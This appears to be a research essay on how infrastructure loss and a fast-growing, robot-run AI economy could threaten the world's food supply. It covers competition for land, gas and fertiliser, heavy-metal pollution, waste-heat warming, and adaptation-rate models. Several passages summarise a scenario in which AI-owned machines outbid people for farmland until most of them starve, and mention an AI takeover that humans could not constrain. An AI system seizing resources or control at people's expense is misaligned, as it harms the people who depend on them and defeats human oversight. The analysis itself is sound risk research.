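| Rice | 32% | 35% |

García Martínez and colleagues report a 37 per cent loss for wheat, but this figure corresponds to the first year, so it understates the lasting damage. Losses also vary greatly by region. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75 per cent of their yields, while most African countries would lose much less because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

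The leftover fuel and fertiliser work much like a store of food, giving people about a year to make wagons and hand tools, train animals and learn new ways to manage pests. After that, the model keeps the inputs at the same low level indefinitely, with no repairs and no further decline.

These estimates are probably too optimistic. Earlier research suggested that yields would fall by 60 per cent, back to pre-industrial levels. The model also estimates the effect of lost inputs by comparing farms that use many inputs with farms that use few. Farmers who have always ploughed with oxen have suitable seed, tools and skills, all of which a farmer whose tractor has just run out of fuel may lack. Moersdorf and colleagues lacked adequate worldwide data on seed. Most maize farmers, for instance, plant hybrid varieties from specialist companies, and seed saved from these may grow poorly.

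Even so, the losses would not make famine inevitable. People now eat only about 55 per cent of the world's crop calories directly. In the later years, farmers would harvest 52 to 65 per cent of today's yields, depending on the crop. If people ate nearly all of these crops directly, they would get roughly as many calories from them as they do now, though they would lose most of their meat and dairy. But much of that food would grow far from the people who needed it.

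Jehn and colleagues also ran their trade model for infrastructure loss. Most countries would lose 25 to 50 per cent of their food imports, about half as much as after the 37-million-tonne nuclear war. Wheat yields in the typical country would fall by a similar amount in both scenarios, but infrastructure loss would spread the damage fairly evenly, whereas the cold after the nuclear war would leave Australia as the only major wheat exporter. If Australia then stopped exporting, the wheat trade would almost end.

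The model leaves out the fuel, lorries and ships that move the food, all of which would be in short supply if industry failed. Jehn and colleagues therefore think infrastructure loss could be the worse disaster.

### What each food depends on

The table compares the main backups. Foods made from wood count as needing no sunlight because people could use trees that have already grown.

| Food | Needs sunlight? | Needs industry? | Main limit |
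|---|---|---|---|
| Crops grown with animals and manure | Yes | No | Yields fall by a third to a half |
| Cattle on grass | Yes | No | More than 30 calories of feed per calorie of beef |
| Simple greenhouses | Yes | A little | Plastic sheeting |
| Seaweed | Some | A little | Iodine, rope and boats |
| Single-cell protein from gas | No | Yes | Long lead time |
| Sugar from wood | No | Yes | Supplies only calories |
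| Mushrooms on logs | No | No | Huge amounts of wood |
| Stored grain | No | No | Runs out |

The foods that could replace the most lost calories each depend on either sunlight or industry. Factories can make protein and sugar if sunlight fails, and farmers can go back to using animals and manure if industry fails. A country that loses both cannot use either plan at full scale, which is why García Martínez and colleagues treat losing both as the worst case.

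When Jehn and colleagues combined the two disasters, many countries lost 70 to 100 per cent of their food imports. The damage was smaller than the sum of the separate effects only because countries that had already lost most of their harvest had little left to lose. For example, if cold alone would leave a country with 40 per cent of its normal harvest, and the loss of industry alone would leave it with 55 per cent, then both together would leave it with 22 per cent (0.40 × 0.55), assuming the effects multiply.

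People would still have stored food, seaweed, mushrooms and whatever crops and grass could grow. These could save many lives, especially in places with good coastlines or small populations, but they would be hard to turn into a full diet for billions of people. Growing enough oyster mushrooms on logs to feed the United States would take about 10 to 20 times as much wood as Americans now harvest each year. Richards also found that small groups cut off from transport, mining, manufacturing and utilities would have far fewer and worse options than a working industrial country.

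People also could not move somewhere safe from every disaster. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on what helps places withstand global catastrophes and found no place that is resilient to all of them. Australia did best across the widest range, but even Australia would need trade and international cooperation. A large industrial base helps, but countries with highly industrialised farming would also lose the most if their power grids failed.

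The two supports could also weaken without failing completely. If harvests shrank while power cuts became more common, a country would need more food factories just as they became harder to build. Its existing factories would also produce less and take longer to repair.

Richards's calculation therefore supports the narrow conclusion that a permanent loss of farming need not starve a country that has about two years of food, its own natural gas and enough heavy industry to build the plants in time. But the plants would still need a steady supply of spare parts, ammonia and gas, which might be difficult to secure if an expanding AI economy competed for the same resources. They would also need more electricity if their surroundings got warmer, because about 55 per cent of it would go to chillers that remove the heat given off by growing bacteria.

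## How would a growing AI economy keep worsening conditions for food?

An economy of robots building more robots would compete with farms and food factories for land, gas and electricity. The first effect would probably be higher prices, which could make food unaffordable for people long before it became impossible to produce. Pollution could build up at the same time, and if energy use kept growing, heat from the machines would eventually warm the whole planet.

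AI does not threaten the world's harvests today, though new data centres can push up electricity prices and strain water supplies nearby. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, report that AI used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and that its use had grown by about 15 per cent a year over the previous five years. Their figures actually cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and run ordinary websites. The total is roughly 50 gigawatts, or a quarter of one per cent of all the energy people use, and at 15 per cent growth a year it doubles about every five years. The worry is about an industrial expansion that would put most of its output into further growth.

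### Outbid for land, energy and fertiliser

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone, which it calls omnicide. In one scenario, which nobody intends, companies hand their correspondence to language models, humanoid robots become common, and some countries grant the robots legal rights. Soon after 2030, robots do almost all paid work and buy most of what the economy produces. In more and more regions, farming then becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Food supplies shrink, fewer and fewer people can compete for food, and most of those still alive die within a few years of the world giving up agriculture.

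These people starve because machines outbid them. Their soil is still fertile and the weather is still good enough for crops.

Solar farms can already earn more per hectare than wheat. A hectare of panels generates about a gigawatt-hour of electricity a year, worth perhaps $30,000 at wholesale prices, while a hectare of wheat sells for around $1,000. Panels cost far more to install, but most farmland remains free of them mainly because people need only so much electricity. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, estimates that panels covering all the world's land could supply about 6,000 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). People now use about 20 terawatts of energy, which would take a third of one per cent of the land. An economy that used every extra terawatt to build more factories would keep needing more. Panels on an area equal to the world's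 cropland, about a tenth of all land, would supply some 600 terawatts, or about five doublings of present energy use.

Builders in a hurry might put solar panels on farmland even while deserts still have room for a lot of them. Farmland is flat, cleared and close to roads and cities, whereas desert sites could need long power lines, which take a great deal of metal.

Losing the fields would not necessarily reduce how much food people could make. By Richards's figures, growing bacteria on hydrogen takes roughly five megawatt-hours of electricity per person per year, so a hectare of solar panels could feed nearly 200 people, compared with about 15 for a hectare of wheat. But someone would have to build the food factories and pay as much for the electricity as the robot makers would. Otherwise, people could go hungry despite having more than enough energy nearby to feed them.

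The same logic applies to fertiliser and energy prices, though Critch and Tsimerman do not discuss them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors in robots and automated factories would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Natural gas prices could rise in the same way. Ammonia plants use gas as both a raw material and a fuel, so they have to match what power stations are willing to pay. When gas prices soared in 2022, many European ammonia plants cut production or shut down.

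Oil might run short even sooner. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, building the machines and structures for an economy four times as large, by today's methods, would use up most of the remaining oil. Farmers need diesel for tractors, and ships need fuel to carry grain. In a comment on the series, Denkenberger, co-founder of ALLFED, pointed out that companies already make oil from coal and natural gas, though production would have to grow a lot. This would also add to the pressure on natural gas prices.

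How long people could keep buying food as prices rise depends on the share of their income they spend on it. If its income stays the same, a family that spends a tenth of it on food can afford the same food after the price doubles three times, while a family that spends half can afford only one doubling.

Growth could also make people richer. Binder calculates that if an automated economy reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services that went to people. Within a decade or so of full automation, it could give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American. The two scenarios differ mainly in who gets the income. Critch and Tsimerman assume that people lose their wages and then their political power, so they cannot buy food or vote for a government that would protect the farms. People who owned land or shares in the robots, or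 whose governments taxed the robots, could still eat. Critch and Tsimerman give no prices or probabilities, and their scenario is weak evidence that events would go this way, but it does show that mass starvation could happen without anyone wanting people dead.

### Pollution that machines can tolerate

In some regions of the same scenario, pollution rises to levels that are toxic to humans but harmless to machines. Salt and acid do corrode real machines, and chip factories need extremely clean air, although they can filter it indoors. But machines can operate despite lead in the soil or the ground-level ozone that damages leaves and reduces harvests.

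Pollutants such as ozone and sulphur dioxide disappear from the lower air within days or weeks once their sources stop, but lead and cadmium can stay in topsoil for centuries. These metals build up with each release, so the soil would keep getting worse even if production stayed constant.

For example, *The AI Industrial Explosion* proposes a solar power system for very fast growth whose parts are made to last only one year, to save energy and materials. A system supplying 1,000 terawatts would contain about 61 million tonnes of lead. Even if the owners recycled 99 per cent of it at each yearly replacement, they would lose about 600,000 tonnes a year. Lead would be scarce by then, so they would have a reason to recycle carefully, but they would not necessarily be doing it to protect farmland.

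### How quickly could the economy double?

Today's factories cannot multiply quickly because they would run out of workers. If robots could do all the work, the limit would be how fast machines, buildings and power plants could produce more of themselves. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates this from American government tables that divide the economy into 398 industries and record what each buys from the others. It replaces the workers with computers and $30,000 robots, then looks for the mix of industries that grows fastest when all output goes into further growth. For a growth rate g, the doubling time is

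doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g

The table shows how the estimate changes as the calculation becomes more realistic. The calculation assumes that factories run day and night except during maintenance.

| What the estimate includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Poorer ores and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 |
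| Time to build and deliver equipment | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 |

A cruder calculation gives a similar result. American manufacturers own about two dollars' worth of buildings and equipment for every dollar of value they add in a year. If they could invest all of that added value in new factories, they would double their capacity in about two years, or perhaps in one if AI systems ran the factories better than people do. Binder also estimates roughly a year, but he uses the same method and much the same data, so his result adds little independent support.

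The expansion would start more slowly than this, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In Binder's simulation, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two years to double again. If total energy use followed that path and then doubled every year, six doublings would take about ten years.

Better methods could make growth faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling for an economy that builds cheaper, short-lived equipment and uses the most economical production methods from any period since 1947. The fastest estimates in the series are for solar power alone and are based on energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to generate the energy used to make it. This is about a year for today's solar farms, but it might be about ten days for a minimal system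 of very thin panels, with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. After allowing for the factories that make the parts and for supply chain delays, the series estimates that such a system could double every ten days to a month.

Denkenberger showed this analysis to an expert on solar panels, who thought the overall concept made sense but would take a lot of research and development. The concept depends on a type of cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Even with cheap power, the whole economy could not double every month, because robots and computer chips have much longer supply chains than solar panels.

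All these figures are estimates of what would be physically possible after full automation, and robots cannot yet do most physical jobs. If the estimates are even roughly right and a food factory takes two years to build, the economy would be two to four times as large when the factory opens as when it was designed.

### From energy use to heat

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. An engine warms the air around it, and light from a screen warms the walls of the room. Dividing the world's energy use by the Earth's surface gives the average waste heat:

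20 × 10¹² watts ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres ≈ 0.04 watts per square metre

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, compare this with the 2.7 watts per square metre of heating from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air. Waste heat hardly matters to the global climate now, though it noticeably warms some large cities.

Six doublings of energy use would multiply the heat it releases by 64, from 0.04 to about 2.5 watts per square metre, nearly as much as those greenhouse gases add. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds a little under 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. That is roughly 0.8 °C for each watt per square metre, so the 2.5 watts would eventually cause about 2 °C of warming, on top of any from greenhouse gases.

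Balbi and Lingam use a simpler model, in which the Earth warms until it radiates away as much heat as it receives. With today's average temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C) and 238 watts per square metre of absorbed sunlight, their formula becomes

warming = 288 × [(1 + Q / 238)^(1/4) − 1]

where Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre. For six doublings it gives only 0.8 °C, because it leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, for instance, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam therefore expect their formula to underestimate the warming.

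| Doublings of energy use | Energy use (terawatts) | Waste heat (W/m²) | Eventual warming without feedbacks | Eventual warming at 0.8 °C per watt |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 3 | 160 | 0.3 | 0.1 °C | 0.3 °C |
| 6 | 1,280 | 2.6 | 0.8 °C | 2 °C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 10 | 3 °C | 8 °C |
| 9 | 10,240 | 20 | 6 °C | – |
| 10 | 20,480 | 41 | 12 °C | – |
| 12 | 81,920 | 164 | 40 °C | – |

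The last column stops at eight doublings because the straight-line estimate describes warming of a few degrees. On a much hotter planet, it could be too high or too low. The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so each further watt causes a little less warming. But some feedbacks could get stronger, and ice and clouds would change in ways nobody can predict from the present climate.

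Balbi and Lingam consider three limits to habitability. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At about 12 °C, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At an average temperature of around 330 kelvin (57 °C), the planet could start losing its water to space. Even without feedbacks, waste heat would warm the Earth to these limits after nine, ten and just over twelve doublings of today's energy use. If energy use grows by 1 per cent a year, Balbi and Lingam expect a planet to become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth. If it doubled every year instead, the growth of the last few centuries of that period would take little more than a decade.

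Farming would suffer before any of these limits were reached, because a few hot days at flowering can ruin a wheat or maize harvest. Industrial regions would also warm more than the global average, because the machines would release their heat there.

### How long the oceans could delay the warming

The oceans heat up slowly, so the planet would reach the temperatures in the table only after a delay. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) estimates that the Earth absorbs 4.76 × 10²³ joules for each degree it warms, mostly in the sea. If energy use doubled every year for six years, people and machines would release about 6 × 10²² joules. By this estimate, the planet would have warmed by only about 0.1 °C by then, out of an eventual 2 °C. The actual warming might be a few times higher, because heat released so quickly has little time to spread into deep water,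 and land warms faster than the sea.

The delay would not help for long if growth continued. After ten yearly doublings, the total heat released would be enough, by the same calculation, to cause 2 °C of warming. The oceans would have postponed that warming by about four years, and far more would follow unless energy use fell.

Unlike the heating from carbon dioxide, waste heat stops as soon as the machines do. If energy use levelled off, waste heat would too, although temperatures would keep rising for decades as the oceans slowly warmed.

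An expansion that ran on fossil fuels would warm the planet sooner. With today's mix of fuels, six yearly doublings would release about 3,400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, enough for roughly another 1.5 °C of warming. The world has enough coal for this, since the coal resources Nachtrieb and Smith list contain about ten times the energy such an expansion would use. The greenhouse gases would stay in the air after the power plants shut down.

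### Why solar power adds less heat

Coal, fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, but most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel would have warmed the ground anyway. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), the first paper in their series, Zhu and Zhu conclude that solar and wind power are thermodynamically safe because they only redirect heat that is already in the environment.

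That is nearly right, but panels are usually darker than the ground beneath them, so they absorb some light that the ground would have reflected back into space. Balbi and Lingam calculate the extra heat as

extra heat = power × (A − Aₛ) / (1 − Aₛ)

where A is the share of sunlight that the surface reflected before, and Aₛ is the share that the panels reflect. If the ground reflected 30 per cent and the panels reflect nothing, the extra heat is 30 per cent of the power produced. This assumes that the panels turn all the light they absorb into electricity. Panels that convert a fifth of it need five times the area, and would add about 1.5 joules of heat for every joule of electricity. A coal or nuclear plant adds about three, of which two escape at the plant and one is released when someone uses the electricity. Solar power would therefore halve the heating with ordinary panels, and could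 cut it further with better ones or on darker ground.

Halving the heat delays the warming by only one doubling of energy use. Solar power also takes the most land. Six doublings would require panels on about a fifth of all land, and nine would require more land than exists. An economy that relied on solar panels on land would run out of space before waste heat alone reached Balbi and Lingam's limits, but by then the panels would have covered the farmland. Fusion plants would leave more room for farms but add more heat.

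### Would the oceans boil?

Discussions of runaway AI growth sometimes mention boiling oceans. Machines that released heat as fast as the Earth absorbs sunlight, a rate 6,000 times today's energy use, would need about 1,000 years to boil the oceans away, even if none of the heat escaped into space. The oceans contain about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water, and heating each kilogram to boiling point and turning it into steam takes about 2.7 million joules, or nearly 4 × 10²⁷ joules in all. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year.

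Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the heavy hydrogen in seawater could release about 4,000 times the energy needed to boil the oceans, if engineers learned to fuse it. But farming would have failed centuries earlier. At that power, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives an average temperature of about 70 °C. People who depend on crops would fare almost as badly on a planet that warmed by 10 °C as on one whose oceans boiled.

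### Do planetary limits fall within six and a half years?

Zhu and Zhu argue that the planet has less than 6.5 years before it crosses a critical threshold. They start from 1.2 °C of warming so far, which leaves 0.3 °C before the threshold of 1.5 °C. With their figure for the heat needed per degree, this gives

0.3 × 4.76 × 10²³ joules ÷ 2.19 × 10²² joules per year ≈ 6.5 years

The last number is the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs from the sun and the energy it sends back into space. Greenhouse gases cause almost all of it. In *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026), Zhu and Zhu themselves put the waste heat from all human activity at only one thirty-sixth of the imbalance. The countdown also assumes AI adds nothing.

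Zhu and Zhu's date for passing 1.5 °C is close to that in many climate projections, which put it at around 2030, but their method is unusual. Their calculation implies warming of almost half a degree per decade, whereas the recent rate has been closer to a quarter, but it also starts further from the threshold than many estimates do. Their claim that an irreversible collapse of the global ecosystem would follow has much less support. Passing 1.5 °C would increase the risk of lasting damage, such as the loss of coral reefs and ice sheets, but their calculation doesn't show that ecosystems or farms would collapse at that temperature.

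They also suggest that waste heat from unrestrained AI could shorten the countdown to four or five years. By their numbers, AI would then have to release heat over those years at an average of 11 to 23 times the current rate from all human activity. Data centres use so little energy today that they would not come close in that time even if their use doubled every year. So the 6.5-year figure is a warning about greenhouse gases, and we can learn very little about AI from it.

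### Would growth level off first?

*Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025) models an economy in which warming from waste heat slows growth. Higher temperatures reduce production and technical progress, which in turn limits the heat. If producers never learn to release less heat per unit of output, waste heat lowers output per person by 1.5 per cent in 2100 and by 86 per cent in 2300, and growth eventually stops. In the long run, the economy can grow only as fast as its heat-saving technology improves.

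This brake might come too late for farmers. The damage formula is based on studies of today's economy, in which people suffer from the heat, but factories run by robots might keep working at temperatures that kill crops. The brake would also lag behind fast growth for a while, because most of the warming comes years after the machines release the heat.

The economists Jones and Tonetti give a different reason to expect slower growth. In their model, every task in the economy is essential, so even unlimited output from some tasks leaves total production finite. A car factory with unlimited steel still cannot finish cars without brakes. Binder accepts that some tasks might resist automation, but expects this to matter only late. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He thinks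 AI would probably have learned to do the remaining task by then.

If growth stopped at twenty times today's energy use, the waste heat would eventually warm the planet by about 0.6 °C, and solar panels would need about 7 per cent of the land. Farming could survive that, but people might still be unable to afford food, because competition for land and gas would begin long before energy use had grown twentyfold.

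Computer chips are another possible bottleneck. In the discussion below *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that companies would struggle to double the production of the most advanced chips every year. The author replied that chips would be only a small part of the new machinery, so builders could compensate for long delivery times by expanding the chip industry more. Another reader asked who would buy all the products. Others answered that machines could use them to build more machines, and that rival countries could absorb any amount of output in an arms race.

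Some materials would run short early. The fast solar design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, five times today's energy use, and reserves of tin before 1,000 terawatts. Builders could extract iodine from seawater and design cells without caesium. Denkenberger raised the problem of gold and silver, which electronics need. By his quick estimate, extracting from ordinary rock as much of them as the world now mines would cost more than the entire economy produces, though he expects people would use less as prices rose. Such shortages change the design and add to its cost. They would reliably protect farms only if the scarce materials had no substitute, and even a shortage that held growth to 1,000 terawatts would allow more than five doublings of today's energy use.

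More efficient machines could do the same work with less energy, but heavy industry has little left to gain. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, so even perfect plants would offset only one doubling of output. Computing has far more room to improve, since today's chips use around 100,000 times the theoretical minimum, but computers would be a small part of an economy made up mainly of construction, metals and machinery. Savings might also encourage more use. Zhu and Zhu expect this, citing the Jevons paradox, the tendency for people to use more of something when efficiency makes it cheaper.

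Governments could ban the expansion or limit it. Binder thinks a complete ban would be very hard to maintain, because any country that allowed the robots would become much richer and better armed within a few years. A narrower law could protect food without stopping all growth. If it kept solar panels off farmland, reserved gas for fertiliser and capped total energy use, the economy could still grow a great deal. This law would slow each country less than a ban, so countries would have less to gain by breaking it. However, human governments could not enforce it after an AI takeover.

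Industry might also move into space, where there is more sunlight and no farmland. Getting rid of heat is hard there because there is no air or water to carry it away. Zhu and Zhu note that a large orbiting data centre would need radiators covering several square kilometres, and that rocket launches would release heat on Earth. Balbi and Lingam still see moving industry into space as one of the few ways to keep growing without making the home planet uninhabitable. If the fast solar design worked, the move could come early. Denkenberger doubts that growth could stay that fast all the way to a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud of solar collectors around the sun, but says the economy might be on track to reach one in about a year. Earth would still have to supply the first rockets, factories and fuel, and how much farmland survived that stage would depend partly on whether the AI systems in charge would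 slow down for people's sake.

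## How fast can conditions worsen before adaptation falls behind?

How well people could cope with a growing AI economy would depend on both how much and how fast it changed their surroundings. Since the early 1990s, evolutionary biologists have studied the similar question of whether a species can survive when its environment keeps changing in one direction. They found that a population trails behind its environment but survives as long as the change stays below a critical rate. If the change is faster than that, the population falls too far behind and dies out.

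### A population chasing a moving target

Great tits raise the most young when their chicks are in the nest while caterpillars are plentiful. As springs get warmer, the caterpillars peak earlier, so the best date for laying eggs moves forward. Birds that lay early now raise more young, which tend to inherit early laying. The average laying date therefore moves earlier too, but it always lags somewhat behind the best date.

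Biologists describe this with the moving-optimum model, where the optimum is the trait that best suits current conditions. Lynch, Gabriel and Wood (1991) worked out a version for plankton in *Adaptive and demographic responses of plankton populations to environmental change*. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande published the standard model in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch tested it with computer simulations in 1995. *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments* (Bürger and Krall, 2004) reviews the main results, which take only a few lines to derive.

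Suppose the optimum moves a distance k in each generation, and natural selection closes a share s of the gap between the population's average and the optimum. Then

new gap = (1 − s) × old gap + k

A well-adapted population evolves slowly at first, so the gap widens. But a wider gap means stronger selection and faster evolution. The gap stops growing once evolution covers the same distance in each generation as the optimum does, which happens when s × gap = k. The population then follows the optimum at a fixed lag:

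lag = k / s

To survive, it must be able to bear the cost of this lag. Let b be the number of surviving offspring each parent would leave if the population were at the optimum, and let V measure how well individuals tolerate being away from it. The number of surviving offspring per parent is then

R = b × e^(−gap² / 2V)

The population shrinks when R is below 1. Setting R to 1 gives the largest gap it can bear, √(2V × ln b), where ln is the natural logarithm. The critical rate of change is the speed at which the lag reaches this size:

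critical rate = s × √(2V × ln b)

For example, if s = 0.04, b = 2 and V = 10, the largest bearable gap is 3.7 units, so the critical rate is about 0.15 units per generation. If the optimum moves 0.1 units per generation, the lag settles at 2.5 and each parent can leave about 1.5 surviving offspring. If it moves 0.2 units, the lag heads towards 5, at which each parent leaves fewer than 0.6.

However, the population starts to decline only when the gap reaches 3.7, which takes about 33 generations at 0.2 units per generation. Until then, every parent can replace itself, and the population stays as large as its habitat allows. Bürger and Krall report that the time from the start of the decline to extinction is typically much shorter than this first period.

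A population that is falling behind may look as if it is coping. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, warn that a species can change steadily along with the climate while falling further behind it. Similarly, a country could introduce a new food every year and still be falling behind as conditions worsen. To find out whether it was, its planners would have to measure how much worse conditions could get before the newest food failed.

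Once the population starts to shrink, it has little chance of catching up. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) explain in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* that the optimum keeps moving while the smaller population loses the inherited variation it needs to evolve. This loss lowers s and widens the gap, and by then even the best-adapted individuals are doing badly.

With a fixed amount of inherited variation, more tolerance can lower the critical rate. Individuals that tolerate a wide range of conditions suffer little from a small gap, so natural selection has little effect on them and the gap grows. A food system might have a similar problem if reserves and subsidies hid the early losses and nobody felt much pressure to change.

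### How fast is too fast for a species?

Biologists often measure the speed of evolution in standard deviations, which describe how much individuals differ. For men's height, one standard deviation is about 7 centimetres. Bürger and Lynch estimated that most species could sustain a rate of evolution of at most a tenth of a standard deviation per generation, and perhaps much less.

Pagel and colleagues simulated 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals each, with characteristics based on studies of wild species. Only about 5 per cent kept up with their environment for 240,000 generations. Half died out within about 141 generations, or 47 if a population was considered doomed once it lost half its members in one generation. The researchers concluded that species could sustain changes of about 2 to 4 per cent of a standard deviation per generation. For men's height, that would be 1.4 to 2.8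 millimetres.

Laboratory populations have changed much faster. Fruit flies in one breeding experiment gained about a fifth of a standard deviation in bristle number per generation, for 75 to 90 generations. But as Pagel and colleagues point out, such experiments typically remove 80 to 95 per cent of the animals in each generation and then restore the population to its original size. Wild populations are not restored in this way. Food stores and imports could similarly cover people's losses while they adapted, but only until the stores ran out or the imports stopped.

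Bürger and Krall report that mild random variation between years, on top of a steady trend in conditions, can shorten the average time to extinction by a factor of ten or more. *Failure of the fittest* (2026) attributes sudden collapses in simulated asexual populations to the chance loss of the best-adapted trait, which models of infinitely large populations miss.

Real species may already be near the limit of how fast they can adapt. Kopp and Matuszewski describe a study which found that even mild climate change would require Dutch great tits to evolve at close to the fastest rate they could sustain. The estimate is uncertain because a second model, which seemed to suit the birds better, implausibly predicted that faster warming would help them.

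### Surviving a single sudden change

If the environment changes once and then stays the same, a population can shrink for a while and still recover. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue. Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt analysed it in 1995, and their *Conservation Implications of Niche Conservatism and Evolution in Heterogeneous Environments* describes it as a race between falling numbers and improving adaptation.

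Suppose the optimum in the earlier example jumps by 5 units and then stops. At first each parent leaves fewer than 0.6 surviving offspring, so the population shrinks. But the gap to the optimum narrows by 4 per cent each generation. After eight generations the gap is below 3.7 units, and the population starts growing again from about 12 per cent of its original size.

A population of 10,000 would fall to about 1,200 and recover. A population of 100 would fall to about 12, and a few unlucky deaths could then wipe it out. So a large population has a much better chance of surviving a single change, just as a large store of food gives people more time to build a replacement.

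The same gap of 5 units drives a population extinct if the optimum keeps moving fast enough to maintain that gap. *Demographic and Genetic Constraints on Evolution* (Gomulkiewicz and Houle, 2009) compares the two cases in one model. After a single shift, a population needs only enough genetic variation to recover before its numbers get dangerously low. Under constant change, it must evolve fast enough to keep replacing itself indefinitely. If it can't, a larger starting population delays extinction but does not prevent it.

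### When speed alone causes failure

A system can also fail because conditions change too quickly, even if it could have survived the same changes at a slower pace. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call this rate-induced tipping and distinguish it from failures in which conditions cross a fixed threshold or a random disturbance pushes the system out of its usual state.

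Their simplest model closely resembles the moving optimum. A system is drawn towards a stable state, which itself drifts at a speed r. If the system closes the distance at a rate β, it follows the stable state at a lag of r / β. It fails when the lag exceeds a maximum distance, the tipping radius, so

critical speed = β × tipping radius

This formula can be too optimistic. In another of the paper's examples, the pull towards the stable state weakens as the system falls behind, so the formula gives a critical speed four times too high. A food system might behave the same way if shortages used up the money, seed and skilled workers it needed to recover. Its quick recovery from small problems would then be a poor guide to how it would handle large ones.

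*A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (Hennessy, Popović and Sattar, 2026) describes predators and prey in a habitat that gradually supports fewer prey. The two species could live together indefinitely at every level of capacity along the way, but the prey can't recover if they fall below a certain number. In one version of the model, the habitat's capacity drops by about a quarter. Both species survive if the drop takes 23 predator lifetimes but die out if it takes eight.

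The predators cause the collapse because their numbers fall too slowly as the habitat shrinks. Soon there are too many of them, and they eat so many prey that the prey population can't recover. People could do the same to fish stocks or breeding herds if they kept eating at the old rate while production fell.

The model is deliberately simple and does not describe any particular species. But the review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) reports the same pattern in several other studies, in which ecosystems cope with slow change but shift abruptly when change is fast enough.

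Much the same is true of the permanent loss of farming that Richards studied. After a sudden disaster in September, American food stocks would run out before the first factories were ready, but the same loss spread over ten years would leave plenty of time to build them.

### How long would a new food source stay useful?

The following calculation applies these ideas to food. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it leaves out a great deal.

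Suppose people decide to build a food source while some disruption, such as pollution or the price of gas, is getting worse. Call its level on that day 1. If it doubles every T months, its level after t months is 2^(t/T). The food source has a design margin m, which means it works until the disruption reaches m times its starting level. That happens after T × log₂(m) months, because log₂(m) is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to m. The source also has a lead time of L months, during which it produces nothing. This gives

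useful life = T × log₂(m) − L

A food source might withstand four times the starting disruption and take ten months to build. If the disruption doubles every 12 months, the source fails after 24 months and is useful for 14. If it doubles every six months, the source fails after 12 months and is useful for only two. Doubling the speed of change cuts the source's useful life by six sevenths because construction still takes ten months.

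At a doubling time of five months, the source would fail on the day it opened. In general, a food source yields food only if T is greater than L / log₂(m). This threshold is the equivalent of a critical rate of change for a single food source.

Doubling the margin from four to eight adds only one doubling time, which is 12 months in the slower case and six in the faster one. If energy use doubled every year, a food source that could withstand 64 times today's waste heat would reach that limit in six years.

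Shortening construction by a month always adds a month of useful life. This favours food sources that people can set up quickly, such as the seaweed farms and simple greenhouses in the nuclear winter plans, provided they can stand the conditions. Richards estimates that a first single-cell protein plant would take almost 29 months to build, even in an emergency. With a margin of four and a disruption that doubled every year, the plant would be obsolete about five months before it was finished. An experienced team that finished in 22.4 months would get less than two months of food from it.

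The disruption need not double at the same rate as the economy. The oceans delay warming, for instance, while the price of a scarce input can rise much faster than total output. So estimates of the economy's doubling time, which range from a few months to about two years, do not directly give T for any particular food.

### What if the disruption does not keep doubling?

The table compares several patterns for a food source that takes ten months to build.

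| How the disruption changes | Useful life with a margin of 4 | Useful life with a margin of 8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doubles every 6 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 14 months | 26 months |
| Rises by the starting amount every 12 months | 26 months | 74 months |
| Doubles every 12 months, then stops at 6 times the starting level | 14 months | No fixed limit |

In the third row, the disruption starts at 1 and rises by 1 each year. Like the disruption that doubles every year, it reaches 2 after one year, so people could not tell them apart from the first year's total alone. But a larger margin helps much more if the rise is steady. Raising the margin from four to eight adds 48 months, compared with 12 when the disruption keeps doubling.

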